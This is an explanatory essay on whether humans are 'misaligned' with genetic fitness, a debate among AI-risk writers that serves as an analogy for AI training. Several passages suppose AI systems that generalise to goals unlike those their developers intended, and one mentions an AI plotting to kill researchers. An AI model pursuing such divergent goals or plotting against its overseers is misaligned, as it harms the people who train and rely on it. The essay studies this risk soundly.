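# Are humans misaligned with inclusive genetic fitness?

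## What does it mean to say that humans are misaligned with genetic fitness?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common because the organisms that carry them leave different numbers of descendants. An organism's fitness is its success in passing on its genes. Humans evolved this way, like every other species, yet hardly anyone lives to pass on their genes. People use contraception, and many who could raise six children stop at two. Several writers on AI risk call this misalignment, a word they otherwise use for an AI system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Other writers find the label absurd for a species with more than eight billion members. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "fitness" and "misaligned" in different senses.

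### Fitness and inclusive fitness

In its simplest form, fitness is a count of offspring. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, uses the example of peppered moths. If a moth has 300 offspring on average and 1% of them live long enough to breed, its fitness is 3. In a city black with soot, birds find pale moths more easily than dark ones. If an allele (a version of a gene) darkens the wings and raises survival to 1.33%, moths that carry it have a fitness of 4. The ratio of dark to pale moths then grows by a third every generation. If the two start out equally common, dark moths make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

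Both kinds of moth are multiplying in this example, but the pale kind's share of the population is shrinking. An allele with a fitness of 2 becomes more common relative to a rival with a fitness of 1, and less common relative to a rival with a fitness of 3. Biologists therefore often track relative gene frequency, which is one gene version's share of the gene pool, instead of its number of copies. For humans the two measures can give different results. A population boom raises the number of copies of nearly every human gene, but can leave every gene's share unchanged.

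Counting offspring alone can't account for a worker bee, which rarely has any and spends its life helping its mother, the queen. William Hamilton, a British biologist, gave the general answer in 1964. A gene can also spread by causing its carrier to help relatives, because relatives are likelier than strangers to carry copies of the same gene. Hamilton's rule states when a gene for helping spreads:

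r × B > C

C is the number of offspring the helper gives up. B is the number of extra offspring the relative has thanks to the help. The remaining term, r, is relatedness: roughly, the chance that a gene in one of them has a copy in the other through a recent common ancestor. It is one half between full siblings, one quarter between half-siblings and one eighth between first cousins. (The familiar figure that any two people share over 99% of their DNA doesn't enter into it, since a gene that everybody carries gains no share from anybody's help.)

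Suppose a woman gives up one child of her own to help her sister raise three more children than she otherwise would. Relatedness times benefit is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she gives up, so her help satisfies the rule. Counting copies of genes gives the same answer. Each of her genes has a one-in-two chance of being in her own child, so on average she loses half a copy. It has a one-in-four chance of being in each niece or nephew, so she gains three quarters of a copy. With only two extra nieces or nephews, she would break even. If she gave the same help to a half-sister, the product would be 0.75 and the rule would not be satisfied. A cousin would have to raise more than eight extra children to satisfy it.

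An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of its own offspring plus its effects on the number of offspring its relatives have, weighted by relatedness. Relatives' offspring count only to the extent that the individual affects their number. An aunt gets no credit for nieces her sister would have had anyway, so merely belonging to a large family doesn't raise anyone's inclusive fitness. In the strict version, we also subtract any of the aunt's own children she had only because other people helped her.

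Writers in the AI debate usually say "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue between Jacob Cannell and TekhneMakre, objected that biologists don't use this phrase and that it conflates an individual's inclusive fitness with the frequency of an allele. Cannell replied that he had taken the phrase from an earlier essay and meant inclusive fitness. The objection seems fair, and an individual's inclusive fitness is the natural meaning here because the dispute is about what people want and do.

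### Functions, motives and proxies

A trait's function is the effect that made the trait spread, while a motive is what the individual wants. For example, the function of hunger is to keep the body supplied with energy, but a hungry person's motive is to get food.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, drew the distinction years before the present argument. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, took the phrase of the title from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, and illustrated it with taste buds. Ancestors who liked sugar and fat got more of the scarcest nutrients and left more descendants. That history is why taste buds exist. What it produced, though, is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reward circuitry, which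 makes a person want more of whatever they have just eaten. Nothing in the sensor refers to offspring. Surrounded by cheap chocolate, its owner may overeat, gain weight, get fewer dates and end up with fewer children. (Yudkowsky offers this chain as an illustration, without data.)

He compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which won't reshape itself when it meets a flat-head screw. The purpose of turning screws existed only in the designer's mind. The taste bud had no designer, only a long line of ancestors who happened to like sugar and happened to reproduce.

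Sweet food is in this sense a proxy, something an organism is motivated to seek that used to correlate with fitness. Sex and status are others. Humans inherited proxies rather than a direct wish for fitness partly because their ancestors had no concept of a gene or of a descendant ten generations away, so they couldn't have formed that wish. Tooby and Cosmides, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, give another reason: selection cannot inspect one organism in one situation and adjust its behaviour. It can only preserve mechanisms that did well on average in the past. *Adaptation executors* observes that if taste buds did pursue fitness, a person short of micronutrients and getting too many calories should begin to find lettuce delicious.

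This is a mainstream view. A commenter on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) who knows the field says that biologists before the 1980s often modelled animals as if they maximised inclusive fitness. The models helped predict how animals forage or choose mates, but few researchers thought they described what goes on in an animal's head. From the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists replaced them with models of specialised mechanisms that respond to food, mates, offspring and kin.

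Proxies differ in how closely they track fitness. Sweetness tracks it only loosely. Wanting children and wanting to protect the children one has track it much more closely, and Sotala points out that people have those desires as well as the desire for sex. So the popular story, in which evolution supplied only lust and contraception then separated sex from reproduction, is too simple. A proxy can stop tracking fitness because the environment changes, as when sugar becomes cheap, or because people deliberately separate the reward from its old result, as when they use condoms.

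### The argument that uses humans as evidence

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score on some measure. The argument treats natural selection as a similar process, with fitness as the measure and humans as the result. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, writes in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and that when their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they did not start eating and mating for its sake: "Instead, they invent condoms". He expects something similar of AI, whose abilities will carry over to situations unlike its training while the good behaviour its developers saw in training will not. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes the claim more generally, arguing that training hard on an exact measure doesn't create a system that keeps pursuing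 that measure when circumstances change. He cites humans as the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book uses the example of sweetness. People who enjoyed sugar were more likely to survive, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win human approval might come to want something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

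The inference from one species to machines needs its own argument. A reader can accept everything above about taste buds and condoms and still reject that inference.

### Two claims inside the premise

Yudkowsky's wording of the premise is that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", which concerns what people aim at. Another common wording concerns what they achieve. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, sets it out in steps: evolution arranged for certain things to feel good so that people would maximise reproductive fitness; people do what feels good; they don't maximise reproductive fitness, and in fact birth rates are dropping everywhere; therefore evolution failed. (Dynomight presents this as an argument many people make. The post responds to Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, whose title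 gives its thesis.)

So there are two claims to test:

1. People do not want fitness as such.
2. People's behaviour falls short of it.

An organism can have high genetic fitness without caring about it, and caring about it doesn't guarantee high fitness. A bacterium has no wants, yet it may divide as fast as its surroundings allow. A man who donates sperm every week for the money may father dozens of children without caring whether any of them exist. A couple may care intensely about continuing the family line but be infertile.

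People who argue for the premise often mix evidence for the two. In the *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* dialogue, TekhneMakre gives four reasons for thinking that humans aren't trying for fitness. Few men are keen to donate sperm. Very many people who could raise children have sex but take care to avoid pregnancy. TekhneMakre feels revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up of copies of TekhneMakre, and actively hopes to end the regime in which copies of DNA multiply. The first two reasons concern conduct, and clinic records or surveys could check them. The last two are TekhneMakre's reports of their own attitudes, which TekhneMakre supposes others share.

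The claim about wanting has a mild form and a strong form. The mild form is that fitness is not the only thing people want. Soares writes that humans "regularly trade other values off against IGF", and he hopes nobody will dispute it. The strong form is that people don't want fitness for its own sake at all. This is harder to establish, and it can't be true of everyone. Cannell mentions men who have gone to great lengths to father children by sperm donation, some of whom committed felonies to do it. TekhneMakre accepts that such men probably count as exceptions, along with women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but replies that there are very few such people.

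The claim about behaviour needs a clear standard, because behaviour always falls short of something. Childlessness alone doesn't show misalignment. As Cannell notes, in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce at all, and a male elephant seal that never mates has usually spent years trying. TekhneMakre proposes a better test: if this individual had merely been trying to reproduce, would it obviously have reproduced more? The answer measures the fitness shortfall, the difference between the reproduction people achieve and the most they could achieve in their circumstances. The size of the shortfall depends on what we assume they could achieve. Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, describes the most demanding version of the accusation, that anyone who cared about genetic proliferation would use modern wealth to raise a family of fifty. A demographer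 who allowed for partners' wishes, housing costs and the prospects of the fiftieth child would arrive at a lower maximum and a smaller shortfall.

### Measuring birth rates

Much of the evidence on behaviour comes from demography. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at the current birth rates for each age. Demographers calculate it by adding up those rates, so if one in ten women aged 25 to 29 gives birth in a given year, those five years contribute 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 children to the total. Because this lifetime is hypothetical, the rate dips for a while when many women postpone their first child, even if they all eventually have as many children as they would have otherwise.

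Replacement level is the fertility at which a generation replaces itself, about 2.1 children per woman where mortality is low. It is above 2 because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and a few girls die before they can have children. Where half of all girls die young, replacement takes about four children per woman, so a large family in an old parish register is weaker evidence of high fitness than the same family would be today.

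The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, and the population grows quickly until birth rates follow. The world is late in this process. A commenter under Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) gave the global fertility rate as 2.3, not far above replacement, with many rich countries well below it.

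Fitness is relative to the rest of the population, so a fertility rate alone doesn't measure it. A woman who raises two children in a country where women average 1.5 passes on more than her share of genes, even though the population is shrinking, while a mother of four passes on less than her share where the average is six surviving children. If everyone's birth rate falls equally, no gene's relative frequency changes. Dynomight's point about falling birth rates therefore supports the claim of a shortfall only when combined with evidence that people could have raised more children than they did.

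### The exchange in order

Most of the dispute took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety write, and on neighbouring sites.

- 5 June 2022: Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin*, with human evolution as its main precedent.
- 2022: Soares makes the same comparison the "central analogy" of his essay on AI alignment.
- 4 October 2022: Soares separates the claim that humans aren't fitness maximisers from bolder claims about AI; *Some humans are fitness maximizers* appears in reply, and its title now carries the label "Deprecated".
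- 2023: Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the inference from evolution to AI.
- 2023: Cannell counts the sheer success of the human species as alignment achieved.
- 19 October 2023: TekhneMakre and Cannell publish their dialogue.
- 2023: Sotala argues that selection favoured particular traits, most of which people still have.
- 2024: Grace suggests that natural selection favours whatever lasts, and that humanity may last very well.
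- 28 January 2025: Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reviews the exchange and proposes a different analogy for AI training.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares bring the argument to a general readership in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

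## Should a species be judged by its results or by its motives?

The premise contains a claim about what people want and a claim about what they achieve, and the two are judged by different standards. A species is aligned with fitness by the outcome standard if it has many gene copies, descendants or members. It is aligned by the motive standard only if individuals want fitness and act for its sake. Soares argued from motives in October 2022, and Cannell argued from results a year later. Much of what they wrote is compatible.

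### Soares's two offers

Soares wrote *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* after people kept disputing the claim in its title. As evidence, he describes two imaginary offers that a fitness maximiser would accept at once.

In one of Soares's thought experiments, a stranger offers to replace someone's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that does the same evolutionary job, such as getting the person to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but does it by cold calculation that is more far-sighted than instinct. If the person worries about seeming dull to potential mates, the stranger will raise their attractiveness just enough to compensate. The offer is designed so that the person loses no fitness and probably gains some. Soares would refuse, and he expects his readers to refuse too. He also asks them to notice, as they search for objections, whether they are counting future children,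 nieces and nephews or defending something they are attached to.

In the other, harsher offer, the person dies now, and an entity made of the same atoms spends its existence spreading that person's genes as effectively as those atoms can. This would be close to the best possible deal for a fitness maximiser, but most people would presumably find it horrible.

Soares has no survey evidence, and a person might turn down the deadly offer from fear of dying. He says he would eagerly accept the same deal if the replacement pursued what he himself would want on full reflection, which suggests that death isn't the obstacle. But he adds that he would expect such an entity to bring him back soon, so fear of death could still explain the difference. The offer about beauty is the better test because nobody dies in it.

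Soares uses the offers to support only his modest claim, that people trade fitness off against other things. His separate, stronger claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Many people want children and love the ones they have, but Soares argues that this is not the same as wanting fitness, since parents would still love children who had given up their genomes. When a powerful agent pursues its goal to an extreme, he argues, a small difference between two goals can lead to very different results.

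A commenter called TurnTrout thought this last step would apply to too many cases. Imagine a copy of TurnTrout who is identical except for also valuing coffee at $40 a month. By Soares's reasoning, the original and the copy should become seriously misaligned once either of them gained great power, and TurnTrout doesn't see why they would. The example shows that Soares needs to say which small differences grow and which stay small. It doesn't weaken the modest claim, since a person can turn down the stranger's offer whether or not the original and the copy would become misaligned.

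### Cannell's score

Cannell's reply, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, is that Soares criticises a detail of the design when "all that matters is the score". Give a typical species of great ape a score of 1, which counts as a mild success. Humans then score more than 10,000 on a measure such as the number of copies of their genes. (Whether to count a gene's copies or its share of the gene pool is a separate dispute.)

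Cannell also argues that a species whose new intelligence worked against its genes would lose interest in reproducing and die out. If this happened often, archaeologists should have found cities built by extinct dinosaurs or elephants, but they have found none. A commenter pointed out that there could be no such cities even if most intelligent species fail this way, because intelligence may be so rare that humans are the first to have it. That seems right, since one known case isn't enough to estimate how often intelligent species fail.

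In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, his dialogue with TekhneMakre, Cannell put the argument more formally:

W[T] = opt(W[0], B(W))

E(W[T]) = large

W[0] is the world roughly 10,000 years ago, and W[T] is the world today. B is what human brains value, a complicated mixture that varies from person to person, and E is the world's score on fitness. The top line means that brains have reshaped the world to suit B over that time, and the bottom line means that the resulting world scores very high on E. If B and E had been badly opposed, this reshaping should have lowered E. Human numbers rose enormously instead, so Cannell concludes that "any misalignment was small in net impact, period".

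The argument does show that what people wanted and what spread their genes were not badly opposed over that period. It doesn't put a limit on the fitness shortfall, because that depends on the score the world would have reached if brains had aimed at E all along, which is missing from both lines. If that score were 1,000,000 on Cannell's scale, humans at 10,000 would be far ahead of any other ape but 99% short of what they could have achieved.

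One commenter challenged Cannell on this, guessing that even a future in which AI goes well would reach only about 1% of the most that evolution could "value". Cannell answered that in most endeavours, reaching less than 1% of the maximum is not failure. Nobody calls a person with $100 billion a failure at being rich just because $100 trillion might be possible. By success he means only that the species avoids extinction or something close to it, and he would still count a surviving population of a few million as a partial success.

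This is a very low standard. Rats meet it, and so does every other species that isn't close to dying out. Cannell sets it there because he is answering people who predict that AI will kill everyone, which would be a score of zero. The standard is reasonable for that purpose, but humans could meet it even if nearly everything Soares claims about them were true.

### The missing wish for grandchildren

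Cannell challenges Soares on motives. He argues that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists defined inclusive fitness in 1964. He also thinks a mind that calculated the genetic consequences of every act would be badly designed. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it has to rely on proxies, and an animal with good proxies will leave more descendants than one that tries to calculate every consequence. On this view, humans did so well partly because they lack a direct wish for fitness.

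Ignorance of genetics can't be the whole reason that people don't aim at fitness. Ancestral humans knew nothing about genes, but they knew what grandchildren were and could count them. Someone who wanted above all to have as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have been aiming at something much closer to fitness than comfort or status is. Many people do want grandchildren, but rarely above all else. Most people would probably find the thought of a hundred grandchildren less appealing than the thought of four, and an everyday desire, such as wanting to finish a good book, can easily outweigh both.

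Perhaps the wish for grandchildren would have been a poor guide in practice, so its weakness did not reduce fitness. Working out that a friendship with a neighbour will eventually lead to an extra grandchild takes time and much foresight, while liking one's friends takes neither. Or perhaps a stronger wish would have raised fitness but never evolved. Soares himself mentions the objection that selection should already have made any small psychological change that greatly raised fitness. TurnTrout doubts this, because selection changes genes, and genes don't directly control something as abstract as a person's willingness to cheat when a particular opportunity comes up. There may be no mutation that strengthens the wish for grandchildren without changing anything else.

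It is hard to know which explanation is correct, and the answer affects how we describe the result. If an obsession with grandchildren would have backfired, Cannell is right that its absence was good design, at least for the conditions of the time. The modest claim about motives is true under either explanation.

### What the dialogue settled and what it left open

By the time of their dialogue, Cannell and TekhneMakre agreed that a few individuals pursue fitness hard and many don't, but they disagreed about whether individuals matter at all.

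Cannell judges alignment by the species as a whole. Selection needs some individuals to fail, so he regards the failures as part of the process, and he says a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is not. TekhneMakre replied that almost all the selection that shaped humans took place within the species, between genes that made their carriers out-reproduce their neighbours and genes that didn't. If selection acted on individual reproduction, individuals are the ones to judge. Cannell thought this irrelevant and compared the species to a large corporation, which still pursues profit even though most of its innovation comes from internal competition.

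A reader of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* tested Cannell's position by asking whether a single superintelligent AI would be a success if it cared about human welfare exactly as much as one randomly chosen person cares about having the greatest possible number of descendants. Cannell said no. He compared it to one medieval person suddenly ruling the world by magic, and put the chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on fitness at somewhere between 50% and 90%. He is more hopeful about the real future because he expects power to be spread among many AI systems. Their selfish aims would conflict, so he expects the little they share, some concern for humanity, to win out.

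So his verdict on the species depends on averaging, which cancels only departures in opposite directions. If one couple has no children because they love travelling and their neighbours have seven because they love babies, the two departures may cancel out. But if most couples in a country prefer two children or fewer, including more couples in the average won't cancel that preference. Widespread low fertility looks like a shared departure.

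Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagreed about whether the reason for a person's childlessness matters. TekhneMakre had proposed asking whether people would obviously have reproduced more if they had been trying to, and thought that for many humans the answer was yes. Cannell dismissed the question, writing that whether someone dies young or chooses to have no children, "these are just failures of different organs or subsystems". A man killed by lightning at twenty and a man who has a vasectomy at twenty both leave no descendants, so they count the same by the outcome standard. TekhneMakre replied that the reason shows what the person was trying to do, which is what a claim about misalignment is about. Even Elon Musk, whom Cannell offered as a man on track for very high fitness, could have far more children if he made a serious effort to donate sperm.

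TekhneMakre's best objection to the outcome standard is that population growth can be a side effect of pursuing other goals. People develop technology for all sorts of reasons, and it gives them power over food supplies and disease, which for a while leads to more copies of human DNA. Food and health are useful for almost any purpose, so a species devoted to music or conquest would also want good harvests, and its numbers would also grow. Growth of this kind is therefore weak evidence that anyone was aiming at it. TekhneMakre argues that to find out what people want, we should look at what they do once they no longer need to gather power as a means to something else.

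Cannell objected that calling the success temporary is circular, because it assumes that humanity will one day abandon its genes and then uses that assumption as evidence that evolution failed. He insisted on counting only what has already happened. That is a fair objection to a bare prediction of doom, but motives exist now, and people can report them. As TekhneMakre put it, "Our stated and felt intentions count as historical evidence about our intentions." Cannell had accepted a similar point about AI in the comments under his own post. He agreed that if researchers could look inside an AI and see it plotting to kill them, they would have valid evidence while they were still alive.

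Past results are good evidence of how a species fares under the conditions that produced them. When conditions change a great deal, people's motives are more informative, because people will keep those motives even though acting on them may no longer promote fitness.

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution, reasoning that evolution has no goals to violate. The dialogue instead proposes "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. TekhneMakre thinks this term describes humans and that the original argument still holds with the new wording.

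### The same quarrel in 1990

Anthropologists and psychologists had argued about a similar question three decades earlier, largely in the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology*. They disagreed about whether researchers can learn how the human mind works by counting people's children, not about whether humans are aligned with anything.

Turke and Betzig (1985), in *Those Who Can Do*, predicted that human behaviour would be "designed to promote maximum reproductive success". They tested a version of this on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll with 446 inhabitants, where a few men earned wages, mostly as schoolteachers. If people strive for wealth and status because this leads to more children, the most successful men should have the largest families, and the men with wages did. Going by the birth rates for each age group, a man who had ever held a paid job would father about eight children in his lifetime,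 compared with about four for a man who had neither a wage nor a place among the chiefs, their advisers and their likely successors.

The chiefs themselves did not fit the prediction, at 3.3 children each. One had no children at all after three marriages that together lasted more than 40 years. Turke and Betzig suspected that venereal disease had left some of the chiefs sterile, which is plausible but came after the fact. (Their paper opens with a thirty-year-old islander asking the anthropologist what brings them there. On hearing that it is to see how he spends his time, he replies that this is easy: "most of us spend our time trying to make babies.")

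In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) argued that correlations like these reveal very little about the mind. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but nobody would study human vision by comparing how many children the two groups have. A useful trait can even be correlated with having fewer children. If fever helps the body fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may still have the fewest children, because they were the sickest. Symons thought researchers should study how a trait is built and what problem it solved in the past.

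Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, made the case with Israeli kibbutzim, where small groups of unrelated children grew up together from infancy and later showed no sexual interest in one another. The likely explanation is a mechanism for avoiding incest. For most of human history, the children someone grew up with were usually siblings, so early closeness was a good cue for kinship, and the mechanism responds to that cue even when the children are unrelated. Avoiding these partners has no obvious fitness benefit, but a researcher determined to find one could always invent it, for instance by claiming that strangers are easier to deceive than childhood companions. Tooby and Cosmides trace the habit of inventing such benefits to a confusion between selection and organisms. Selection behaves somewhat as if it had the goal of spreading genes, so people assume that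 organisms have that goal.

Alexander, in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, argued for the opposite order: researchers have to study behaviour and its reproductive effects before they can say what a mental mechanism is for, because selection affects the mechanism only through the behaviour it produces. Turke (1990) took the same side in his reply, *Just do it*.

The two camps disagreed less about motives than it might seem. Alexander wrote that people may seek status because it tends to bring power, which brings wealth, which brings the means to raise children, though they may vehemently deny that reproduction is their goal. According to Symons, researchers on Alexander's side regularly denied that humans consciously strive for fitness, and some argued that people spread their genes more effectively when they don't know they are doing it. Symons went further and denied any general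 drive for fitness, conscious or not. He compared such a drive to a chess program whose only instruction is to win.

Symons's paper also contains early versions of both sides of the later dispute. He repeats Tooby's remark that people since the invention of farming can't have behaved too badly for their fitness, because their numbers have grown so much. This is a short version of Cannell's argument. But Symons also observes that people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and that they know it. Everyone has come across couples of ordinary means with very large families, and few people copy them. This supports TekhneMakre better than a low birth rate alone, because it shows that people could have had larger families and chose not to.

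### Four cases

A person can want fitness, achieve it, or both. Hardly anyone wants fitness under that name, so the top row of this table uses the closest common desire, a strong wish for children.

| | Many descendants | Few or no descendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants fitness, or something close to it** | A woman who freely decides to have a dozen children | The Ifaluk chief with three marriages and no children, described by Turke and Betzig, if he wanted a family |
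| **Wants other things** | Elon Musk, whom both Cannell and TekhneMakre describe as not really aiming at fitness | Smokers among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest, described by Symons |

The anthropologist Robert Bailey found in his fieldwork that some Efe would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer Efe men were less likely to find wives. Nobody smokes in order to have descendants, and smoking probably left some Efe men with fewer than they would otherwise have had.

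The outcome standard groups people by the table's columns. The childless chief falls in with the smokers, although he may have spent forty years trying for a child. Musk and the mother of twelve also end up together, although only her family size follows from what she is aiming at. If large families became a serious obstacle to everything else people care about, she would be more likely than Musk to keep having children, but that difference can't be seen by counting their present descendants.

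If a species is aligned only when its members want to spread their genes, almost no species passes. No gorilla has ever wanted this, so strictly applied, the motive standard makes humans no more misaligned than any other animal, and somewhat less so if a few of them really do want fitness. The standard can also penalize motives that lead to more offspring. A parent who loves their children without thinking about genetics may well raise more of them than one who judges every decision by its expected effect on the number of great-grandchildren.

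## If natural selection intends nothing, what could humans be misaligned with?

Natural selection has no intentions, but the outcome standard and the motive standard both need a target to judge humans against. Whether humans count as misaligned depends on the target, and people in this dispute have proposed at least five: a gene's share of the gene pool, the number of its copies, the survival of the lineage, the spread of inherited traits whatever carries them, and existence in general.

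### A gene can spread while the population shrinks

A gene's share and its number of copies are easy to confuse, because in a growing population a successful gene usually gains on both. An invented example separates them. Suppose that carriers of gene A always have 10% more offspring than everyone else, perhaps because they take food from their neighbours. They waste much of what they take, so everybody does worse as carriers become more common. If p is A's share of the population, a non-carrier leaves 1.05 × (1 − 0.2p) offspring and a carrier leaves 1.1 times as many. (To keep the sums simple, each individual has one parent and one copy of the gene.)

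| A's share | Change in non-carriers per generation | Change in carriers | Change in whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | +5.0% | +15.5% | +5.0% |
| 25% | −0.3% | +9.7% | +2.2% |
| 50% | −5.5% | +4.0% | −0.8% |
| 75% | −10.8% | −1.8% | −4.1% |
| 100% | (none left) | −7.6% | −7.6% |

Carriers do better than non-carriers in every row, so A's share keeps rising until everyone has it. The population stops growing when that share reaches about 44%. It grows by 5% a generation at the start, but by the end it shrinks by nearly 8% a generation, which halves it every nine generations. Once A's share passes 67%, the number of copies of A also falls, even though selection still favours it.

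Sotala takes a similar case from a textbook. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. The trees spread, but once every plant is a tree they shade one another, and each has put so much into growing wood that it bears less fruit than a bush used to. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) describes a real gene conflict in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. One variant of the X chromosome destroys sperm that carry a Y chromosome. Males with the variant produce far fewer viable sperm, but all of those sperm carry it. If the variant reached every male, no more sons would be born and the population would die out.

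### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price found a general way to write such changes around 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the usual form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any property we can measure in each parent, and z̄ is its average. An individual's fitness, w, is its number of offspring, and w̄ is the average fitness. The left side is the change in the average property over one generation, multiplied by average fitness. The covariance on the right is the part due to selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the property tend to have more offspring. The last term covers everything else that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation.

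For gene A, let z be 1 in carriers and 0 in everyone else, so z̄ is A's share. The last term is zero because offspring inherit the gene exactly. When half the population carries A, carriers leave 1.0395 offspring each and non-carriers 0.945. The covariance is ½ × ½ × 0.0945, or about 0.0236. Dividing by the average fitness of 0.992 gives 0.024, so A's share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation, while the population shrinks. If everyone had ten times as many offspring, the covariance and the average would both be ten times larger, so A's share would rise by the same amount.

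A commenter under Grace's essay argued against her that no term in the Price equation rewards total existence. That is true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the equation tracks an average and a total could hardly appear in it as a reward. An ecologist who wanted to predict the number of flies would write a different equation. Frank stresses that Price's formula is an identity, true of any two populations once we know which descendants came from which ancestors. It can't establish what evolution is for, but it does show that total numbers don't affect which of two rival genes gains share.

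### Humans scored by share, number and survival

If the target is a gene's share, the human species cannot do well or badly, because the shares of all the versions of a human gene always add up to 100%. Only individuals, families or particular genes can gain, and they gain at the expense of others. In the original complaint that opens *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre wrote that humans, given their opportunities, "very very obviously fail to maximize the relative frequency of their genes". That complaint was about individuals, and on this target it is correct for most people, though how far they fall short is a question for demographers.

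Whether humans count as misaligned also depends on which gene pool we consider. Human genes have gained enormously as a share of all great ape genes. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* questions whether selection always depends on relative fitness, since the total rate at which life on Earth copies its DNA isn't fixed. But for selection among humans, the relevant pool is human, because a gene competes with the other versions that could occupy the same place in a human genome, not with a chimpanzee's genes. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, the biologist Alan Grafen similarly treats a species' total reproductive value (roughly, its members' combined contribution to the future gene pool) as constant, so an individual's value is always relative.

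Cannell's target is number of copies, and humans do extremely well on it. But selection doesn't favour large numbers as such. It would have favoured gene A just as steadily if A had reduced humanity to a few thousand people. Nor does selection favour survival of the lineage as such. Humans have survived so far, like every other living species, but selection within a species has no foresight and can favour a gene that ends the species. People can reasonably care about numbers and survival, but both are poor candidates for what selection was selecting for.

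### Traits or molecules?

The 2026 essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to measuring fitness by counting DNA. Biologists use "gene" for both a unit of heredity (the Mendelian gene) and a stretch of a DNA molecule (the molecular gene). The essay argues that only the Mendelian gene matters to selection, because extra molecules that never reach a new individual add nothing to fitness. Animals could multiply their DNA with almost no burden by duplicating the genome a few extra times in every cell, but they don't. Human red blood cells even discard their nuclei, along with the DNA inside.

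The essay argues that it is confused to say people care about passing on some of their traits but not about their genes, because passing on inherited traits is what propagating genes consists of. Most people want there to be many future people who resemble them in body and mind, so the essay concludes that humans are somewhat aligned with propagating their genes. Descendants without DNA would presumably also count, if they inherited the traits.

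The point about molecules is right, apart from special cases such as viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, which the essay mentions. But the conclusion about people goes too far. Someone who hopes that there will be humans in a thousand years, with two legs and a sense of humour, is hoping that traits nearly everyone already has will survive. Selection acts on the differences between people, and this hope can be fulfilled even if other people have all the children and the person's own gene variants disappear. To be aligned with selection on this target, the person would have to want the inherited traits that set them apart to become more common, and few people seem to care about that.

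### Existence in general

Grace's target is the broadest. In her view, natural selection in its truest sense favours whatever tends to exist, with or without genes: animals that reproduce, ideas that people remember, tools that are easy to copy, even rocks at the bottoms of mountains. She thinks humans have a decent chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting an extremely long time, even if they don't have fifty children each. This surprises her, since the urges that might take them there evolved for life in 200,000 BC. She doesn't claim that people are trying as hard as they could, and she thinks they have a large chance of wrecking their prospects.

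Some replies make the result look less surprising. One commenter pointed out that surviving and settling the galaxy, like good harvests, are useful for almost any goal. Another observed that a burnt-out universe is also a very persistent pattern, in which case nearly any process ends up serving existence. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* accepted a similar conclusion about natural selection: "We can never be misaligned with it, it's just what's happening." But a standard that everything meets can't be used to judge whether humans are misaligned.

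TekhneMakre has a better reason for setting aside the general tendency of self-copying patterns to become common. That tendency is distinct from the particular history that led from the first cells through a long line of apes to humans, and almost all the selection that shaped human bodies and minds took place in that history. The general tendency is so weak that being aligned or misaligned with it means very little.

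### Sotala's moth breeder

Sotala rejects the search for one general target. He imagines a moth breeder who likes pale wings. From 100 moths, the breeder picks all 36 with two copies of the pale allele, 36 of the 48 with one pale and one dark, and 8 of the 16 with two dark. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the original 120 pale alleles leave 5,400 copies and the 80 dark ones leave 2,600. An allele's fitness is the average number of copies it leaves, which is 45 for pale and 32.5 for dark.

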